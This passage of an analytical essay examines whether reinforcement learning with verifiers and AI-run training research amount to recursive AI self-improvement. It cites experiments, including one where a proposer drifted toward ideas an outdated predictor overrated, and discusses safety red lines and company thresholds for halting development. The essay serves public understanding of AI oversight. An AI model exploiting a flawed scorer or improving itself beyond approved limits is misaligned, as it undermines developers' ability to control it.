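where $c$ is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, $e$ that of research effort to capability, and $r$ the long-run return of efficiency to research effort. If the three multiply to 0.6, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and the effect dies away.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent.

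Taken at face value, 9 against 15 means the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. If that ratio stayed constant, an improvement from new staff or chips would eventually be worth 2.5 times what it would be without the loop, by the sum that opened this section ($1+0.6+0.36+\dots=2.5$). Progress would be much faster than before but would still depend on those outside inputs.

The estimate could easily be wrong. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's criticism of survey answers applies here too. The return to research, $r$, is also uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold. If research effort triples every year, $r$ is about 1.1 on the low estimate ($\log3.5/\log3$) and 2.1 on the high one. With the higher value, the loop would need only about half as much help from AI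 to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

Crossing that threshold wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasts or spreads. Some algorithms are near a natural limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. If AI helps mostly with such algorithms, progress would speed up briefly and then slow. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at other work.

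### Compute and experiments

Algorithms have improved while the inputs to research were also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year staff numbers at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. Nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when these inputs stay fixed. Revenue from more capable models also pays for more chips, so AI itself may keep the inputs growing. This loop is slower because companies have to build the chips and the power supply first.

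Experiments are probably the tightest limit on AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If every idea needs an experiment, an AI that has ten times as many ideas on the same chips mostly produces a longer queue of experiments. Better judgement about which ideas to try would shorten the queue, but researchers don't know how far judgement can replace experiments.

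In LM2LM, training one 486-million-weight model took about 45 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues calculate that at that rate, testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over \$16 million, for models far smaller than the ones people use. They avoided most of this by having GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's result from records of past experiments, and ran only 200 real experiments.

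The predictions stayed useful only because the predictor received results from new experiments. When it kept its original 100 records, the proposer drifted towards ideas that the predictor overrated. The predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72 percent early on to 37 percent by the end, which is worse than chance. With fresh results from the proposer's most promising ideas, it was still right 61 percent of the time.

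## The argument that this is AI improving AI, premise by premise

LM2LM and RSI Arena try to get AI systems to run training research. A short argument concludes that this isn't necessary, because AI already improves AI, and does so recursively, whenever a language model trains on its own attempts:

1. The model produced the outputs it trained on.
2. Training on those outputs made it better.
3. So the model improved itself.
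4. A better model produces better outputs to train on.
5. So the improvement is recursive.

Three other cases are useful for testing it: AlphaGo Zero; natural selection, which adapts animals to their surroundings without anyone directing it; and a student who works through 200 old exam questions and checks her results against the answers at the back of the book. An objection probably proves too much if it also implies that the student didn't teach herself.

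| | Student | AlphaGo Zero | Natural selection | Language model in RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | Her solutions | Moves in games against itself | Offspring | Attempts |
| What sorts good from bad | The answer key | The rules of Go | Survival and reproduction | A verifier |
| What it starts with | Years of lessons | The rules and random weights | Inherited genes | Weights trained on human text |
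| Who chooses the practice | Mostly the student | Engineers | Nobody | Engineers |
| Whether the way of improving changes | She can learn to study better | The search code is fixed, but the network guiding it improves | Mutation rates can evolve | The training code is fixed, but the model writing the attempts improves |

### Human text behind the attempts

R1-Zero wrote the 5.3 million attempts it trained on, but it could do so only because its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people. One could argue that the attempts are rearranged human mathematics, and that the model produced them only as a photocopier produces a letter.

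Most of the model's attempts had no original to copy, so comparing it to a photocopier is too harsh. A student also owes nearly everything she knows to teachers and books, but a solution she works out is still hers. Natural selection works with much smaller changes, since a human child carries roughly 70 new mutations in a genome of three billion letters. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so a program can learn from its own output without human examples, at least where exact rules decide who won.

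What the model learned in pretraining matters more for judging how much credit reinforcement learning deserves. Reinforcement learning produced most of R1-Zero's final AIME score, but only by building on that earlier learning. The model did produce the outputs, but this is a smaller achievement than it sounds.

### Outputs without verdicts

The claim that training on those outputs made the model better is false as it stands. If a model trains on everything it writes, right or wrong, the average update is zero, because the probabilities of all attempts add up to 1. Each sample still moves the weights in a random direction, and over many generations rare outputs disappear, as in model collapse. This is very similar to genetic drift, in which a small population without selection loses variants by chance and does not become better adapted.

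The model improves because something also scores the outputs. For the idealised update used earlier to explain sharpening, the match with natural selection is exact. If type $a$ makes up a share $p(a)$ of a population and leaves $w(a)$ offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

$$p'(a)=\frac{p(a)\,w(a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,w(a')}$$

With $w(a)=e^{r(a)/b}$, this formula describes how a reward shifts probability between answers. If a type makes up a quarter of a population and each member leaves twice as many offspring as members of other types, it makes up 40 percent of the next generation. Likewise, a correct answer with a starting probability of 0.25 rises to 0.4 if the reward gives it twice the weight of the others.

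Some of the gains only make an old ability reliable, but that still counts as getting better. A student who got half of the exam questions right before practising and nine-tenths afterwards has improved, even if she learned no new theorem. The word "better" is more doubtful when a developer claims more than the tests covered. Chen and colleagues call it a scope gap when a study claims improvement in open-ended domains but tests only on tasks that a computer can check. R1-Zero's results support the claim that it got better at mathematics, programming and similar tasks, but it remained a poor general assistant.

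### Whether the model did the improving

Even if we repair the premises, so that the model wrote the attempts and training on them with verdicts made it better, it doesn't follow that the model improved itself. In one cancer treatment, doctors take immune cells from a patient, alter them to attack the tumour and put them back. The patient produced the cells that made her better, but we say the doctors treated her. By the same reasoning, the credit for the improvement from RLVR should go to the verifier, the optimiser (the program that turns verdicts into weight changes) and the engineers.

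*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which proposes formal criteria for recursive improvement, tests whether a system contributes to its successor by varying some part of the system and checking whether the production of the successor changes. Language models pass easily. Absolute Zero's procedure added 10.2 points to a Qwen coding model and only 3.2 to a Llama model of similar size, so it matters which model writes the problems and attempts. But replacing an answer key with a vote also changes the result, so the test can show that the model contributes but not that it contributes more than the answer key.

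Probably no test could determine how much of the gain came from the model's attempts and how much from the verdicts on them. Without verdicts the average update is zero, and without attempts there is nothing to score. The gain depends on both together, much as a rectangle's area depends on both its width and its height.

The student's case also counts against giving the verifier most of the credit. The back of the book contains "6" and no hint of how to get there, so we don't credit the answer key with her learning. Likewise, the rules of Go determined who won 4.9 million games, but they contain no good strategies. The argument about the optimiser depends on what "the model" means. The optimiser is outside the model if the term means only a file of weights, but inside it if the term means the whole training system, just as the chemistry that changes the student's brain is part of the student.

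The engineers' claim to credit is harder to dismiss. A pigeon breeder gets credit for a breed by choosing which birds mate, even though the birds supply all the genes. RLVR is more like breeding than natural selection, because people chose what counts as success.

The student also chooses to practise. She skips the questions she finds easy, and when she gets one wrong she tries to find out why. A model in RLVR does none of this. In standard GRPO, the verdict is used only to compute the update and isn't part of the text the model processes. The model is more like a student who never learns which of her solutions were right, but whose brain somebody adjusts overnight so that the right ones come more easily, and we would say that this person had trained her.

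The best reply is that "itself" doesn't always imply a decision. A cut heals itself, and people say AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, though it chose neither its search method nor its training schedule. A model in RLVR improves itself in this weak sense, but not in the way a person does by deciding to improve and working out how.

Some newer systems come closer to the stronger sense. SEAL's model writes its own training text, and in one experiment it also set its own learning rate. The agents in RSI Arena chose the data and wrote the training code, but for a different model. None of this requires the AI to understand what an update will do to its weights. Engineers can't predict that in much detail either, so understanding is probably the wrong thing to require.

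Saying "the model improved itself" can make it sound as if nobody decided what the model would become. In RLVR, people choose the problems and the reward and decide when to stop training, so they are still responsible for whatever behaviour the reward encourages.

### Better answers can teach less

The claim that a better model produces better outputs to train on conflates the quality of the outputs with how much a model can learn from them. For example, a student who gets all 200 questions right has written excellent solutions but can learn nothing more from the answer key.

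GRPO's mixed groups already showed that learning slows at high pass rates, and the same thing happens in evolution. For a single problem, let the probability of each attempt be proportional to $p(a)\,e^{s\,r(a)}$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the total amount of selection so far. The pass rate $P$ then rises at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{ds}=P(1-P)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 0.0099 at 1 percent or 99 percent, where the pass rate rises about 25 times more slowly. The biologist Ronald Fisher found the same relation in evolution, where the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, and selection uses up that variance.

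On a fixed problem, the claim is right up to a pass rate of one half and wrong after that. A defender can answer that the problems don't have to stay fixed. The student can buy a harder book, and predators face a new problem when their prey get faster. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. For language models, the self-play systems described earlier show how hard it is to keep producing new problems that can be graded reliably.

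### Teaching a beginner and making progress

The procedure that improves a model may stay the same even if the model's outputs become better training data. R1-Zero's last update followed essentially the same procedure as its first. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots and other physical systems, where a successor can score higher because it has more experience or a stronger starting point, without any better mechanism of improvement.

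A defender can reply that the model is part of the improver, since it writes the training material. A swap test of that claim has to compare the improver with an earlier version of whatever holds its knowledge. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes using an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) if the knowledge is in the weights, and an earlier copy of the memory store if the knowledge is there. But a later version of a model could win such a test just by passing on what it already knew. In an invented example, a model needs 1,000 updates to get from 40 to 50 percent on a test, then 1,500 to get from 50 to 60. A fresh copy of the original, trained on attempts by the 50-percent version, reaches 50 percent in only 300 updates. The 50-percent version passes the swap test because the original learns faster from its attempts, yet its own next ten points took 1.5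 times as many updates as the previous ten.

*From Grind to Grasp* sets the harder requirement that a successor achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. The paper calls this recursive improvement only when it happens over several generations. The loops whose gains shrink every round probably fail this test, though it is hard to say which gains on a percentage score are comparable.

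The student can pass the test for recursion. Suppose she notices that most of her mistakes come from misreading the question, and starts to underline what it asks for. The next chapter takes her three hours instead of five, with the same kind of answer key. Evolution has done something similar without an agent. The genes for copying and repairing DNA affect the mutation rate, so selection can change how much variation there is to select from. Sexual reproduction also brings together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Recursion therefore doesn't need an agent that chooses or understands its improvements, so the agency objection counts against saying that a system "improved itself" but not against calling the improvement "recursive".

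Srikanth and colleagues turn the idea into a practical rule for AI research agents. An improved agent should take over the job of improving agents only if it does that job better than the agent that produced it. Their own test was inconclusive. The new agent showed no obvious loss of skill, but the test did not establish that it was better, as the rule requires.

### Six methods compared

"AI improving AI" can mean at least four things. A model can produce the text that a model learns from. An AI system can decide how to change the training, as a researcher would. The process can be recursive, in the sense of an improver gain. Or it can be fully autonomous, as Anthropic's definition requires.

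The last column of the table covers the projects described in the previous section and a similar one, A-Evolve-Training. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that this system tested training techniques on a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds and used the results to change its later experiments. The model's scores improved modestly.

| | Imitation | Self-training | Bootstrapping | RLVR | Self-set problems | AI-run training research |
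| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the problem | People | People | People | People | The model | People |
| Writes the attempt | People | The model | The model | The model | The model | An AI agent |
| Gives the verdict | None needed | The model | A verifier | A verifier | Code, a vote or a judge | Tests that people chose |
| Designs the procedure | People | People | People | People | People | People and AI |
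| Better product | Yes | Yes, until it collapses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulation | Not the aim | A few rounds | A few rounds, more on addition | Thousands of updates in long runs | Up to ten rounds | Some |
| Repeatability | Yes | On some models | On several models | On many models, with some collapses | On several models | Few reruns |
| Improver gain | No | Only if the model counts as improver | Only if the model counts as improver | Only if the model counts as improver | Only if the model counts as improver | One case, without a loop |
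| Compounding | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Sense of "AI improving AI" | None | Source | Source | Source | Source | Researcher |

The repeatability row is generous because it counts gains that recur with different models as well as full reruns of one loop. "Only if the model counts" marks a possibility that a swap test would still have to confirm. Imitation would meet the "source" sense if another model had written the demonstrations, as in distillation.

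The number of roles a model takes over is a poor measure of how recursive a system is. With self-set problems, the model writes the questions, attempts them, and sometimes judges the attempts, but most such loops stall within a few rounds. In LM2LM, people supply the tasks and the reward, yet it shows the clearest gain in the improver.

### Who uses the label, and for what

The public argument over recursive self-improvement (RSI) is mostly about AI as a researcher, not about models that train on their own attempts. Thickstun told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, that a kind of RSI had gone on for years, since people use models to write code for those models' successors. A model that had learned only by imitation could write that code. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) gives much the same reason for writing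 that RSI "may already be underway".

TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, also uses the term broadly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes it as writing that AI has shown "a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement.

Thickstun and Aguirre disagree about how far the stronger form has come. Thickstun says experiments in having AI models train new ones have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps, and he cites Anthropic's charts of how much of its research its models do. He calls the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The charts are weak evidence for his forecast, because models doing a larger share of the research doesn't show that their work is becoming more inventive, but his worry doesn't depend on the exact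 date. Semafor mentions a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though saying it could happen is a fairly weak claim.

The companies themselves differ in tone:

- Anthropic writes that RSI is "not inevitable". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the scenario it considers most likely is one in which AI keeps speeding up engineering while people stay in control of model research.
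- OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".
- Elon Musk said in March 2026 that every new model at his company xAI "is built by the one before it". He added that the process wasn't fully automated yet, but might be by the end of the year and would be by 2027 at the latest.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wants systems that stay "within limits" and has rejected the goal of an unbounded one with a high degree of autonomy.

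Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. He also pointed out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined their own performance through feedback for decades. So he accepts that RLVR-style training is self-improvement but thinks it shows very little about whether AI can do the research needed for a more powerful successor, which seems right.

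Bentley is less convincing when he says that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A student, for example, can get better at learning with the brain she has. His conditions are more plausible for improvement that continues for years, where chips and experiments become the limit. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, makes that narrower point when he cites "data and compute bottlenecks".

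Some of the doubt concerns motives. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, instead questions whether AI will ever reach a clear point where it no longer depends on people. She expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. The table of methods fits her view, since AI can take over the roles one at a time.

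### What the wording decides

The definition matters in practice once a rule depends on it. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines. According to the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, took part. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the proposal.

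Ordinary RLVR doesn't cross this line on any natural reading, because people approve the training run and assist by supplying the problems, the verifier and the optimiser. It would cross the line only if every update needed its own approval, since nobody individually approved R1-Zero's 10,400 updates. But on that reading, nearly all machine learning would cross it too, including imitation if that counts as the model improving itself.

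More autonomous systems are harder to classify. If an agent could train a model as capable as itself with only a person's approval, it would be doing so without human assistance, and the wording seems to require both. The agents in RSI Arena had plenty of help and produced models much weaker than themselves. Because the line covers what a system is "able to" do, a system could cross it without ever having improved itself. Evaluators would therefore have to give a model the tools and see how far it gets. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines.

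OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a different approach. It covers "AI Self-improvement", which it defines as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that increases the system's own capability. RLVR is a training method and not an ability, so using it doesn't bring a model into this category. What matters is how much the finished model helps researchers, even if it learned everything from demonstrations. There are two thresholds:

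| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet stricter security standards |
| Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

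The framework gives the example of a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3 (two of OpenAI's reasoning models), happening in four weeks. Suppose engineers invented a much better form of RLVR and got that much progress every four weeks. The model would write every attempt, but people would have made the discovery. Whether the company had to stop would depend on whether the model was "causing" the progress, which is again a question of credit. The framework equates recursive self-improvement with "fully automated AI R&D", which suggests that this case shouldn't count, but nobody could distinguish it from full automation by measuring elapsed time.

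A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the Critical threshold for a different reason. It argues that progress at five times the old speed for several months would let about three years of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to act. That figure assumes roughly seven months; three months would give 15 months of progress. The post also objects that the framework doesn't define "generation", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that had no outside evaluator.

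The post proposes halting development once a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, but a model could finish long tasks in other fields without speeding up AI research.

OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* cites the model's cybersecurity skills as the reason, not self-improvement. The definitions may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

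In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asks for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". As a voluntary start, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes full RSI as an AI system improving its capabilities and then using "those gains to enhance itself". Read literally, that description fits R1-Zero, whose better attempts became its next training material.

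The pledge is narrower. It doesn't cover the attempts a model writes in RLVR, because the model writes them during training, before the 14 days begin. It is less clear whether Anthropic could use the finished model during those two weeks to write practice problems for its successor, since that could count as either research or routine production.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. Even if a takeoff ran through six more generations of Claude, which he thinks is optimistic, the six waits would total only 84 days.

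*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, does not use the term. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, however the system came about, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, so RLVR on those systems would stop too. The bill covers systems whose training took at least $10^{25}$ operations.

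That makes the rule easy to apply, but it can miss the very systems that the argument is about. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active weight per token. For R1-Zero's base model this gives

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

or a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would have had to use twice as much computation as pretraining before the bill covered R1-Zero.
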